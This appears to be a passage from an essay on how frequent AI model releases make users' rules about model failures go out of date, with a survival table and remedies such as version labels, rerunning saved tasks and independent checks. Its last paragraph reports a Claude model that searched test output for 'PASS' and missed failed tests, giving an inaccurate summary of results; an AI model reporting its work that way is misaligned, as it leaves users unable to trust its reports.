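The pace of releases roughly indicates how often users need to reconsider their rules. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both had successors by 17 November, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were therefore each the newest version of their line for at most 11 weeks.

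Some rules still work after a new release. If releases come every 11 weeks and each rule has the same chance of surviving each one, half of a user's rules will have stopped working after the following times.

| Chance that a rule survives a release | Time until half have expired |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 weeks |
| 80% | About 8 months |
| 90% | About 17 months |

No study seems to have measured these chances, so the table shows only how much depends on them. Changes between releases, like those to Claude Code, would shorten the times. Rules based on how a whole class of systems works should last longer. For example, Willison's caution about text from untrusted sources will stay useful as long as LLMs can't reliably tell instructions from other text.

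Release dates also don't show when a particular user's system changes. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) reports that most paying ChatGPT subscribers couldn't use the new model on its first day. A forum tip based on the new model might have been wrong for everyone who didn't have it.

At this pace, relearning can take up much of a version's life. A user who does a task five times a week and needs 30 examples to judge a new version will take six of the 11 weeks to do so.

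### Keeping rules up to date

The easiest remedy is to put the model's version and the date on every rule, as good failure reports already do. Readers can then see which rules are old. But neither a new version number nor an unchanged one shows whether a rule still holds. In the Claude Code case, the models' names stayed the same, so a useful label would also have needed the program's version and the effort setting. Some developers can stay on an old version for a while, but in 2023 OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

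Users can instead save some old tasks with known answers and run them again after an update to see whether the model really fails on tasks it used to handle, and whether a different prompt restores the right answer. A small set of tasks can reveal only large changes. To reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%, a user would need roughly 1,800 tasks for each version. Tests can also miss the conditions that cause a failure. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and a user who ran old tasks in a fresh session would not have encountered the bug that appeared after an hour's break.

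Developers could do this work and tell users what has changed. Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning their analysis on each new model and releasing the model with updated behaviour descriptions. Bansal and colleagues object that frequent updates would mean retraining users repeatedly, and that the changes may be too numerous or too complicated to summarise. Developers also can't describe a change they haven't noticed. Anthropic, for example, began investigating complaints in early March and didn't resolve the last problem until 20 April.

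The remaining option is to rely on checks that work for any model, such as running a program's tests or looking up a deadline on the official website. An update can't make these checks obsolete, because they depend on the task and not on where a particular model fails. The drawback is the extra work, since users have to check good answers as well as bad ones. If a model errs on one task in 20, most checks will turn up no error, and people may stop checking.

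Even a durable check has to be independent of the model. One complaint that The AI Downside collected in September 2026 was about a Claude model that ran a set of tests and searched the results for the word "PASS", missing the tests that had failed. A programmer who made a habit of running tests but relied on the model's summary of the results would still have missed the errors.
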